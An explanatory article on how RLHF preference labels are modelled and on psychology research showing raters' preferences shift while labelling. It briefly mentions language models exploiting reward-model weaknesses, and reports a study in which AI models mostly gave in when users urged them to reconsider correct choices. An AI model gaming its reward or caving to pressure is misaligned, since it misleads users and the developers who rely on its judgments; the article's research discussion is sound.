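# Training on feedback from raters whose preferences form while they label

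## What preference labels are assumed to measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers gather thousands of these picks, train a reward model to predict them, and then adjust the AI model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They usually treat each pick mathematically as a report, with some error, of a preference the rater already holds. Sixty years of research on judgment give reasons to doubt this. People often form a preference while answering, answer differently when the wording changes, or answer without having any view. A rater who compares hundreds of outputs may also come to want different things from them.

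### From one comparison to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer. The label consists of the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected one, so it does not show whether the rater cared about the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply.

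To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Solving for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P)), so if raters choose A in 70% of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If they choose A in 90%, the gap is about 2.2. The predicted choices depend only on the gap, so scores of 5.85 and 5 predict the same choices as scores of 0.85 and 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, therefore calls the zero level arbitrary for each prompt.

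Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Many pairs have only one label, so a figure like 70% often can't be observed directly, and the reward model must infer the score gap from other comparisons with similar features. Developers then optimize the language model for a high average score, minus a penalty that grows as its outputs diverge from those of a reference model. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty limits how much a mistaken score can change the language model, but it does not correct the score.

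People are no longer the only source of comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists AI feedback and automatic task verifiers beside human raters. The large developers still pay for human judgments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes crowd workers who help improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google's July summary of Gemini's training data (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the material for post-training.

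Research on reward models combines preference data from different sources. *RightDiff* (2026) uses professional annotators' preferences from the public dataset HelpSteer3 along with, among other things, pairs of programs in which one version contains a deliberate bug. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains on 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which include critiques derived from human ones. Companies also pay for human comparisons to evaluate finished models. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that the evaluation company Arena reached annualized revenue of about 100 million dollars within about eight months of launching its testing service for businesses.

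### The assumption behind the formula

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the usual reading of a label into three assumptions: the rater has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. In the Bradley-Terry model, these assumptions mean that each output has a fixed score and the error in each choice is independent of the errors in all the others.

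Under the basic formula, each comparison adds a separate term to the quantity that training maximizes, so the order in which raters made their judgments doesn't affect the best-fitting scores. The formula also has no variable for the time of day, the previous item or the side of the screen. It requires the gaps between scores to add up. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gap between A and C is about 1.69, and A should beat C about 84% of the time. A rater who judges one pair on accuracy and the next on tone may not fit this pattern.

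Ghafouri and colleagues think the assumptions are reasonable when raters understand the criterion in the same way, hold views that persist, and use an interface that does not distort them. Many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably qualify, including the one about South Africa. Lambert is more critical, arguing that almost none of the conditions that would justify a single utility function hold in RLHF, and that preferences "drift during and after labeling". Ghafouri and colleagues' conditional view is more useful for judging a particular labeling campaign. It is also easier to defend, because the evidence for unstable answers comes mainly from questions on which people have conflicting reasons or little prior opinion. Safety training and personalization, where Ghafouri and colleagues say human preferences remain central, raise many such questions.

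### Four accounts of a label

Suppose a rater compares two replies to someone whose father has died. One is short and warm, and the other explains how to arrange a funeral. The rater picks the warm one. There are at least four accounts of what that choice records.

When a rater picks the warmer of two responses, the label may express a stored preference, meaning the rater already favored warmth in such cases and would pick the same way tomorrow, apart from slips. It may express a discovered preference, which the rater had in some sense but came to know only through practice, so early picks are less reliable than later ones. It may express a constructed preference, which the rater formed on the spot from whatever was salient, perhaps a sad phrase in the request. Or it may be a non-attitude, because the rater had no preference but had to answer. The reward model receives the same label in every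 case, so researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking the same person again, at another time or in another way.

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students about the same pairs of bets in two ways. The bets in each pair had nearly equal expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar, while the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2. The students first chose a bet from each pair, and after about an hour of other work they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If both answers came from a single stored value, the chosen bet should have received the higher price. Yet 127 of the students put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they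 had chosen the safer bet. It was rare for students to price the safer bet higher after choosing the long shot. Students who reversed had rated their preferences as strong as other students had, so indifference is an unlikely explanation.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested an assumption very close to the one in RLHF, that each person had one true preference, the same in both tasks, and that independent errors sometimes flipped the answer. No valid probability of truly preferring the safer bet fitted the results. The closest was a half, which would make reversals equally common in both directions. But in the first experiment, people chose the safer bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in 3.1%.

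Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that the two tasks draw attention to different features. Someone setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts downward, usually too little. Someone choosing between bets can compare their odds and losses directly. In a second experiment, the difference in possible losses predicted choices but not prices, while the ratio of possible winnings predicted prices but not choices. They also published part of an interview with a student who chose the safer bet all three times, but priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

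Practice and money did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash, went through the questions three times, and heard their first two answers before giving a final one. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. After the third experiment, the interviewer pressed 11 students about their inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after seeing how an opponent could exploit them for points, and two refused. The interviews fit two readings. The nine who changed an answer may have found out what they already wanted, or they may have constructed a new answer from a new consideration the interviewer had given them, the wish to be consistent.

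These results come from gambles, and the size of the effect may not be the same for text. But labeling tasks differ in a similar way, since raters score a single output in some interfaces and choose between two in others.

### What survey panels add

Lichtenstein and Slovic varied the question, whereas survey panels ask the same people the same question again after months or years. The political scientist Philip Converse used a panel that followed American voters for four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, though 10 would have done so by chance. Answers from the first interview predicted those in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the earlier answers should have been worse predictors.

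Converse concluded in 1964 that the panel contained two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered more or less at random. The term non-attitude comes from the second group. This two-group model fitted answers to a question about the role of government and private business in housing and electric power almost perfectly, but it fitted answers on other issues less well.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes the main reply to Converse, which is that nearly everyone has a stable attitude but vague questions measure it badly. This is the stored-preference account with a large error term. Zaller and Feldman object that this "error" makes up half or more of the variation in typical items, and that nobody has explained where it comes from. They also reject Converse's explanation, at least for ordinary issues. In their account, most people hold conflicting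 considerations, or reasons to favor one side or the other, and answer a question by averaging over the ones that come to mind. Recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind.

Zaller and Feldman's evidence includes a 1987 study that interviewed people twice, a month apart, and asked what they had been thinking about. One teacher first wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. Interviewers asked half the respondents to think aloud before answering, and roughly three quarters of them showed some conflict on each issue. The other half reported their thoughts just after answering, and those thoughts correlated with their answers at about 0.7. Zaller and Feldman grant that this does not prove that the thoughts caused the answers. A split-sample experiment from the Cold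 War gives more direct support for the role of recent thoughts. Only 37% of respondents agreed that the United States should admit communist reporters when interviewers asked outright, compared with 73% when interviewers first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the distinction to feedback on AI outputs. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers class the first case as a non-attitude, because a greeting offers nothing to have a preference about, and the second as a constructed preference, because a neutral reply can look either balanced or evasive. They rely on their own reading of the content to classify the cases, since the scores alone show only that the ratings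 changed.

Unstable labels can still be informative. If a rater picks A in 75% of contexts, a reward model can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from legitimate considerations. But they object that a rater who flips a coin or follows the surface wording also produces percentages, and the Bradley-Terry model treats those the same way.

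### Variation between raters, within raters and over time

The 70% from the earlier calculation can arise in several ways. Suppose 100 raters each judge the same pair once:

| What the raters are like | Share choosing A | Expected share giving the same answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 70 firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B | 70% | 100% |
| Each picks A with probability 0.7 on any occasion | 70% | 58% |
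| 40 firmly prefer A, 60 pick at random | 70% | 70% |

The fitted gap is 0.85 in all three rows. In the first, raters disagree with one another but each is consistent, so the developer has to decide whose preference counts. In the second, the raters are alike, but each one's answers vary. In the third, everyone who has a preference has the same one. A single round of labels cannot distinguish these cases, but a second round from the same raters can, if they do not simply answer from memory.

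Raters who give the same labels every time may still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Clearer instructions may then do more good than a model of diverse tastes.

Variation within a rater also needs to be classified by time scale. Within a single comparison, an option's placement on the left or right can affect the judgment, which is a position effect. Across items, earlier material can change the judgment of a later item, as the question about American reporters did. This is a sequence effect, and randomly swapping left and right does not remove it. Over a session or a whole campaign, a rater's judgments of comparable items may shift systematically, which is rater drift. The survey panels span years but are weak evidence for drift. Zaller and Feldman cite analyses of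 panels with three and five waves in which almost all the instability was random. Random instability makes a rater's individual labels less reliable without shifting them in a consistent direction over time, whereas under rater drift, labels from the last week of a campaign would favor different outputs than labels from the first week.

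## How choosing and explaining change what a rater prefers

Labeling may itself cause rater drift. After picking one answer over another, a rater may like the chosen answer more, or start to care more about whatever made it look better. Psychologists have tested this idea since 1956, but much of their early evidence had a statistical flaw. Experiments that correct the flaw still find an effect, though a smaller one.

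### Liking what one has chosen

The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the standard test, the free-choice experiment. Participants rate a set of items, such as posters, foods or music albums, then choose between two they rated about equally, and finally rate everything again (Izuma and Murayama, 2013, *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*). The researcher measures the "spread", the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's. If the chosen poster goes from 6 to 7 and the rejected one from 6 to 5, the spread is 2.

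Brehm and many later researchers found positive spread. They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. Every good feature of the rejected poster conflicts with the choice, so the participant feels better after deciding that the poster was not so good. If raters did the same, some of their preferences would come from their earlier labels.

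In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) objected that the experiment would produce spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are noisy, so a participant who gives two items the same rating may still like one of them more. The choice reveals which one, and the second ratings tend to favor that item.

Suppose 100 raters each give outputs A and B a 6 out of 10, but these ratings are noisy. In fact, 50 of the raters like A at 7 and B at 5, the other 50 like A at 5 and B at 7, and these preferences never change. When they choose, 80 pick the output they like more and 20 pick the other by mistake. When they rate again, they give their favorite a 7 and the other output a 5 on average. For the 80, the chosen output has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, a spread of 2. For the 20, the spread is −2. The average spread is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 ×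 (−2) = 1.2 points, and a researcher using Brehm's method would attribute all of it to the act of choosing.

The same mistake can occur in experiments that look only at choices. In a 2007 study, four-year-olds chose between two stickers they had rated equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third one with the same rating. They took the rejected sticker 37% of the time. The researchers compared this with 50% and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. But if a child picks sticker A over sticker B, and C is the third sticker, only three orders of preference are possible: ABC, ACB and CAB. B comes before C in just one of them. Chen and Risen therefore expect a child with fixed preferences to take B about a third of the time, which is close to the observed 37%.

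*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* identifies errors in Chen and Risen's formal proof but acknowledges that they might be fixable. The objection holds even without the proof, because Izuma and Murayama simulated participants whose true preferences never changed and still found spread. The simulation also produced more spread after difficult choices than after easy ones, a pattern researchers had long taken as a sign of dissonance.

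### What remains after the correction

Chen and Risen's solution was to have some participants choose last. In their first experiment, 80 students ranked 15 art prints twice and chose between the two prints they had initially ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before the second ranking, and their spread was 2.20 ranks. The other half chose after the second ranking, and their spread was already 1.75 ranks before they knew they would face this choice. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Chen and Risen then analyzed the same data in one of the traditional ways, which drops people who chose their lower-ranked print, but only from the group that chose before the second ranking. This analysis appeared to show a significant effect of choosing.

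Those students made 12 choices and expected to receive only one of the prints they picked, so they may have had little dissonance to reduce. In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive whichever print they chose. Spread was 1.94 ranks when the choice came between the rankings and 0.94 when it came last, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06). If the difference is real, choosing caused about half of the spread that researchers using the traditional design would have attributed to it.

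Another correction is to use choices that cannot reflect existing preferences. In a study that Izuma and Murayama review, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two vacation destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen for two milliseconds. The screen actually showed nonsense strings. Participants still gave higher ratings afterward to the destinations they believed they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, the ratings did not change.

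Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that used corrected designs, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that publication bias explained it. If spread is normally distributed, a random person who has chosen would show more spread than a random person who has not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if choosing had no effect. Izuma and Murayama had earlier pooled four corrected studies and found an effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in a meta-analysis of traditional studies.

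Choosing changes preferences, but the size of the effect in labeling is uncertain. Chen and Risen saw signs of an effect only when participants expected to keep their choice, and raters do not keep the answers they pick. Extra liking for a particular output also cannot affect later labels if that output never appears again. It could matter when raters compare several answers to the same prompt two at a time, because the winner of the first comparison would have an advantage in the next.

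### Changing the weight of a feature

If choosing changes how much a rater values a feature, it would affect more comparisons than if it changed only their view of a single output. A rater who comes to value brevity more after picking a brief answer can carry that preference into the next comparison, even when the topic is new. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, tested for such changes using job offers. Eighty students first rated how desirable they found features such as a cubicle or a short commute, and how important salary, vacation, office and commute were to them. They then read offers from two companies. Splendor offered a private office and a short commute, while Bonnie's Best offered a higher salary and more vacation. After choosing, the students rated the features again.

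To sway the choice, the researchers randomly gave one company a location in a fun part of town and the other one in a dull industrial area. Most students chose the company with the good location (92% when it was Splendor, 72% when it was Bonnie's Best). Their other ratings then shifted to fit the choice. Students who chose Splendor came to rate its features more favorably and its rival's less favorably, though location has no bearing on how pleasant a private office is. Simon and colleagues call this a coherence shift. In their explanation, the features affect the emerging decision, which in turn affects how the person evaluates the features.

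Chen and Risen's objection is weaker against this design than against Brehm's, because everyone compared the same two offers, whatever their first ratings. If each rating were a stable preference plus fresh noise, the students who chose Splendor and those who chose Bonnie's Best should have differed as much before the choice as after it, but the gap grew. A passing mood that affected both the choice and the later ratings could still explain part of the growth.

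In a second experiment, Simon and colleagues tested whether the shift begins before the decision. They removed the location difference and told 80 students to hold off deciding because another corporation might buy one of the companies. The students rated the features while they waited, then named the offer they were leaning toward, and then chose. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers favor Splendor, the ratings of students who later chose Bonnie's Best moved from −0.07 at the start to −0.22 while waiting and −0.27 after choosing. The ratings of those who chose Splendor went from 0.06 to 0.07 to 0.11, but this change was not significant. The shift therefore clearly preceded the decision in only one of the two groups. *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* reports similar shifts in ratings of pleasure and nutrition across five experiments with snacks. The shifts were larger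 for harder choices, but the simulated participants with fixed preferences showed that pattern too.

How long the shifts last determines how many later labels they can affect. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, repeated the job task with 28 students and tested them again a week later. By then, the desirability ratings no longer differed significantly from their starting level, but the importance ratings had not clearly returned to theirs. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance ratings for features that favored the student's choice and for those that counted against it both started at 5.7. They were 5.9 and 4.6 after the decision, and 5.2 and 4.8 a week later. The gap narrowed mainly because the favorable features lost importance. The small rise for the unfavorable ones was not statistically significant.

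A second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, measured desirability again after 10 to 15 minutes. Three of the four groups of choosers had returned to their starting level. The group that chose Bonnie's Best, which made up 63% of the students, had not, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this. They stress that the shifts strengthened existing preferences and that they found no sign of reversals.

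A rater who judges one pair a minute would make ten more judgments in the ten minutes before such a shift faded, and each could produce a shift of its own. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak mention earlier work on legal decisions in which a shift in one decision carried over to a later one on similar issues. The follow-up paper adds that changes probably last longer when the features are new to the person, as they are for a first-time parent choosing a stroller. New raters may be in the same position when they first weigh, say, a cautious answer against a complete one.

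Strengthening a rater's existing preference does not change which output they label as better in that comparison, but it can inflate their rating if they are then asked how much better it is. Developers who train on these strength ratings should expect some exaggeration, mainly in close comparisons if the snack results hold for text.

### Giving reasons

Some labeling interfaces ask raters to explain their choices to make them take more care. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, found that giving reasons can make judgments worse. They compared how 49 college students and a group of experts rated the same strawberry jams. Students who analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply judged the jams. The result was similar when 243 students evaluated college courses.

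According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the proposed explanation is that introspection draws attention to salient but irrelevant features. A taster may find it easy to write about how chunky a jam is, even if that has little to do with how much they enjoy it. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that attitudes are most likely to shift when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs about it conflict, or when a contrary reason is on their mind. A rater who compares two explanations of an unfamiliar tax rule may well meet all of these conditions. A numbered list or a confident tone is easier for the rater to put into words than a gap in the reasoning.

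The jam study is small, and direct replications, successful or failed, are hard to find. It also uses experts as the standard, which makes sense for judging the accuracy of a tax answer but less so for learning what ordinary users enjoy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes formed by thinking about reasons could be better informed than the ones they replace. The evidence is good enough to expect that asking for reasons before a choice will change some choices, but not good enough to predict whether labels would get better or worse.

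### Explaining a choice one did not make

People can also give reasons for a choice they never made. In experiments on "choice blindness", the researcher secretly swaps the outcome of a choice and asks the participant to explain it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants saw each pair for four seconds and pointed to the face they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of those six, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had not chosen.

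Participants noticed 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% while rating the two faces a moment later. They claimed to have noticed a further 13% when the experimenter asked at the end, so about two thirds went undetected. Many people explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

Johansson and colleagues then showed the same pairs again without swapping any. Participants repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap, even counting the swaps they had noticed. Since the experimenters decided at random which choices to swap, preferences that participants already had can't explain the difference. Believing they had chosen a face, and defending and rating it as their own, made people more likely to choose it later. The faces were similar in type and participants saw them only briefly, so many of the original preferences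 may have been weak.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to comparisons of AI outputs. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences released by Anthropic. After some of the choices, a new page showed a single answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. For four of each person's 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs.

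One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed an answer that called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate.

That case was not typical. Wu sorted the justifications by content:

| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
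|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped answer | 21% |
| Only general praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly adopted the substituted answer. More people wrote about the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and either didn't read the page closely or didn't bother to object. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned the mismatch. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterward.

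The 91% figure doesn't measure label errors, because participants chose with both answers in view and the interface recorded their choices before the swap. All 200 labels matched what the participants had picked. Wu argues that people who notice a swap without objecting leave the same corrupted signal as those who miss it, but this is true only if something has already corrupted the label, such as a software fault that reverses two answers. Participants also didn't judge the swapped pairs again, so the experiment doesn't show whether the carry-over that Johansson and colleagues found with faces occurs with AI outputs. Wu's separate experiment, which trains reward models on deliberately reversed labels, doesn't show this either, because the human study gives no reversal rate to use in it.

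The human study does show that a justification page is a poor check on whether a system has recorded the right choice. It also casts doubt on whether written reasons reflect why the rater chose. More than a third of the justifications had no specific content, and about a fifth described an answer the person had rejected. This matters for developers who train on written critiques as well as labels.

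Wu also had 15 AI models from 2024 and 2025 compare two answers, then told them they had preferred the one they rejected. Nine models accepted the false report in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When a user instead urged them to reconsider a correctly reported choice, the median model gave in 91% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report in 1.5% of cases when its earlier reasoning was in view and in 52% when its first reply had contained only its choice, so its apparent memory of its preference depended largely on rereading what it had written.

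### Knowing that the answers train an AI

Raters can also choose differently depending on what they think the choice is for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so a person who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. Participants responded to offers from people or from an AI, and some knew that their responses would train an AI to make proposals.

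Across five experiments, people who thought they were training an AI changed their behavior to teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could expect to benefit. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts of 1 to 6 dollars, according to WashU's account of the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, the same researchers found that people gave up earnings to make an AI fair even when only others would face it.

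Participants who had trained the AI kept up their new behavior when they later played again, even though they had learned that their responses would no longer train anything. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit. A cautious reading is that it carried over to the next session, since one more session can't show how long it would last.

It is less clear why people change. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), participants would have earned the most, both at the time and later, by accepting unfair offers, but those training the AI rejected them anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign of intuition, but someone who had thought carefully and wanted a fair AI would make the same choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites the research as evidence that annotators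 sometimes override their own judgments to instill norms in a model. That goes somewhat beyond the ultimatum game experiments, because the participants were players with money at stake, while a paid rater usually gives up nothing by picking one answer over another.

The comparison still matters for RLHF because raters normally know that they are shaping an AI. A rater may enjoy a sarcastic reply and still reject it because they think a model should not talk to people that way. The label then records a view about how AI should behave, and a reward model that uses it as a measure of personal enjoyment will be inaccurate. Developers may well prefer the view about AI, and they can ask for it directly. The persistence result is a reason to ask some raters what they enjoy and others how AI should behave, or at least not to assume that a rater can switch between these questions without the first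 affecting the answer to the second.

### When to ask for reasons or a second answer

Asking raters for reasons before they choose can change their choice, as in the jam study. If the interface records the choice first, the explanation can't change that label, but it may make the rater more attached to the features it mentions and so affect the next few labels. Developers who want explanations should save the label first and store any later revision as a separate answer. The explanation page should keep both outputs on screen and mark the chosen one. Wu's page showed only one output, though Wu notes that professional platforms often show both.

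A developer could measure the remaining effect with little extra work by requesting explanations for a random fraction of comparisons and checking whether raters' subsequent labels differ from those they give after unexplained choices. Explanations may be worth some distortion when they reveal that a rater misunderstood the instructions or when they give experts something to check. There is only weak evidence that asking for explanations generally makes raters more careful.

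Repeating a comparison can separate a rater's stable preferences from random ones only if the first answer has not influenced the second. A rater who sees the same pair two minutes later may remember the choice, and may also have come to like the chosen output more. Agreement between the two answers would then overstate how stable the preference was beforehand. In the job-offer experiments, one large group had not returned to its starting point after 15 minutes, which suggests waiting much longer, preferably several days. The interface should also not remind raters of what they chose the first time. In the face experiment, a false belief about an earlier choice changed many later choices, and a true reminder could plausibly hold a rater to a choice they would no longer make.

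## Deciding which stage of a rater's judgment to train on

Suppose a rater picks the longer of two otherwise similar answers 70% of the time at the start of a campaign and 30% of the time at the end. If developers pool equal numbers of labels from both periods, the longer answer wins half its comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to them gives both answers the same score, even though the rater had a preference about length at both stages. Developers who expect judgments to change have to decide whether to train on first impressions, practiced judgments, or the judgments a rater would stand by after reflection.

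### The case for each stage

First impressions are the strongest candidate for training when the aim is to please ordinary users, because most people read only one answer to their question. A rater on the 300th comparison may be tired of a friendly opening that users still like. There is also some evidence from consumer research that asking people more questions can make their answers worse predictors of what they do elsewhere.

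It is better to train on the judgments raters make after practice when quality takes skill to see. A new rater may take a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, and learn otherwise only after checking a few confident answers. Users can't see the error either, but they would want the model trained on the judgment of someone who can.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a case for reflection in a 2015 email exchange with the economist Robert Sugden, who published it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024). Kahneman argued that people regard some of their choices as closer to their "true self", usually those they make when they are calm, have time to think and see the question in a broad frame. In one example, people were asked whether they would buy a new ticket after losing the first one, and whether they would buy a ticket after losing the same amount of cash.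 Those who considered the lost ticket first often said no, then switched to yes after considering the lost cash, while those who considered the cash first said yes to both. Kahneman called these observations informal, and took them to mean that people trust the broader question more.

Sugden doubted that people have stable views about which of their selves is the true one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Sugden, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux object to economists who reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Kahneman accepted that on some questions, people who discover their own inconsistency are "dumbfounded" and can't say which answer is theirs.

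Kahneman's argument supports training on the later answer only when raters themselves prefer it. Developers can check this by storing two independent answers from each rater, then showing the rater both and asking which one they prefer. Making raters write out their reasons doesn't replace this check, because doing so in the jam study moved people's judgments away from the experts'.

### Whether practice uncovers a preference

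The case for training on practiced judgments would be much stronger if practice revealed preferences that raters already had. The economist Charles Plott proposed this idea, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden summarizes it, each person has coherent preferences, but biases can hide them on unfamiliar tasks. With enough incentive and experience, people arrive at "considered choices" that reflect their stable preferences. On this view, a developer should discard early labels or give them less weight.

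Kahneman objected that Plott explained rational behavior and errors separately, as if only errors needed a psychological explanation. He gave the example that people overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. Similarly, whatever makes a rater's late judgments look settled, such as the instructions, the examples or a habit of skimming, needs examining as much as whatever made the early ones erratic.

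Plott's hypothesis also requires that people learn from their experience. Someone who buys a wine learns whether it was a good choice by drinking it. A rater who picks the better of two answers about a tax deduction rarely files the return, so even after a lot of practice, such as 200 comparisons, the rater may have little information about which choices were good. Sugden and colleagues found in their own experiments that violations of standard decision theory often persisted even with repetition and real incentives.

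### An arbitrary start, followed consistently

A rival theory holds that practice can make people consistent without revealing any earlier preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then the most they would pay. A random draw decided whether one of these answers would lead to a real purchase.

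Students whose digits were in the top fifth of the range offered 56 dollars on average for a keyboard, and students in the bottom fifth offered 16, though the digits have nothing to do with the keyboard's value. Across the six products, the correlation between the number and the price was between 0.32 and 0.52. The students did not seem to know what the products were worth to them, but over 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

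Ariely and colleagues explain this with a student who would pay somewhere between 5 and 30 dollars for the ordinary wine and between 10 and 50 for the rare one. At a price of 25 dollars, the student could say yes or no to either. If the student happens to say yes to the ordinary wine, they must value the rare one at more than 25, and every later price has to be consistent with that. The answers then seem to come from settled values, but a different first answer would have led to different values.

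Two of their later experiments tested how long the first answer lasts. In one, 132 participants considered a hypothetical offer of 10 or 50 cents, or no offer, and then named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise again. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for 40. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, but the gap between them did not close over nine trials, even though they had heard the noise and knew what they were pricing. In the other experiment, 44 students considered hypothetical offers of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order, each for a different noise. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three numbers. Those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered an offer of 90, and those who had started at 90 asked for 63, although they had just considered an offer of 10.

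Later studies have mostly found a smaller anchoring effect. Maniadis, Levine and Fudenberg (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran the product experiment with 116 students and found correlations of 0.12 to 0.29 on the four items most like the originals. Students with the highest numbers offered 1.3 to 1.8 times as much as those with the lowest, compared with 2.2 to 3.5 times in the original. Drawing numbers from a deck of cards instead of using social security digits made no significant difference, and neither did running the study outside a classroom.

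Another team repeated the noise experiment and reported that it failed to replicate. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, replied that the new data were consistent with either a sizable effect or none. Nearly half the participants' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low number to pull them down. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of numerical judgment, finds a large average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, but smaller or no effects when the number is random or participants have incentives. Both conditions applied in the product experiment, so the original figures are probably too high for similar tasks, though some effect is likely.

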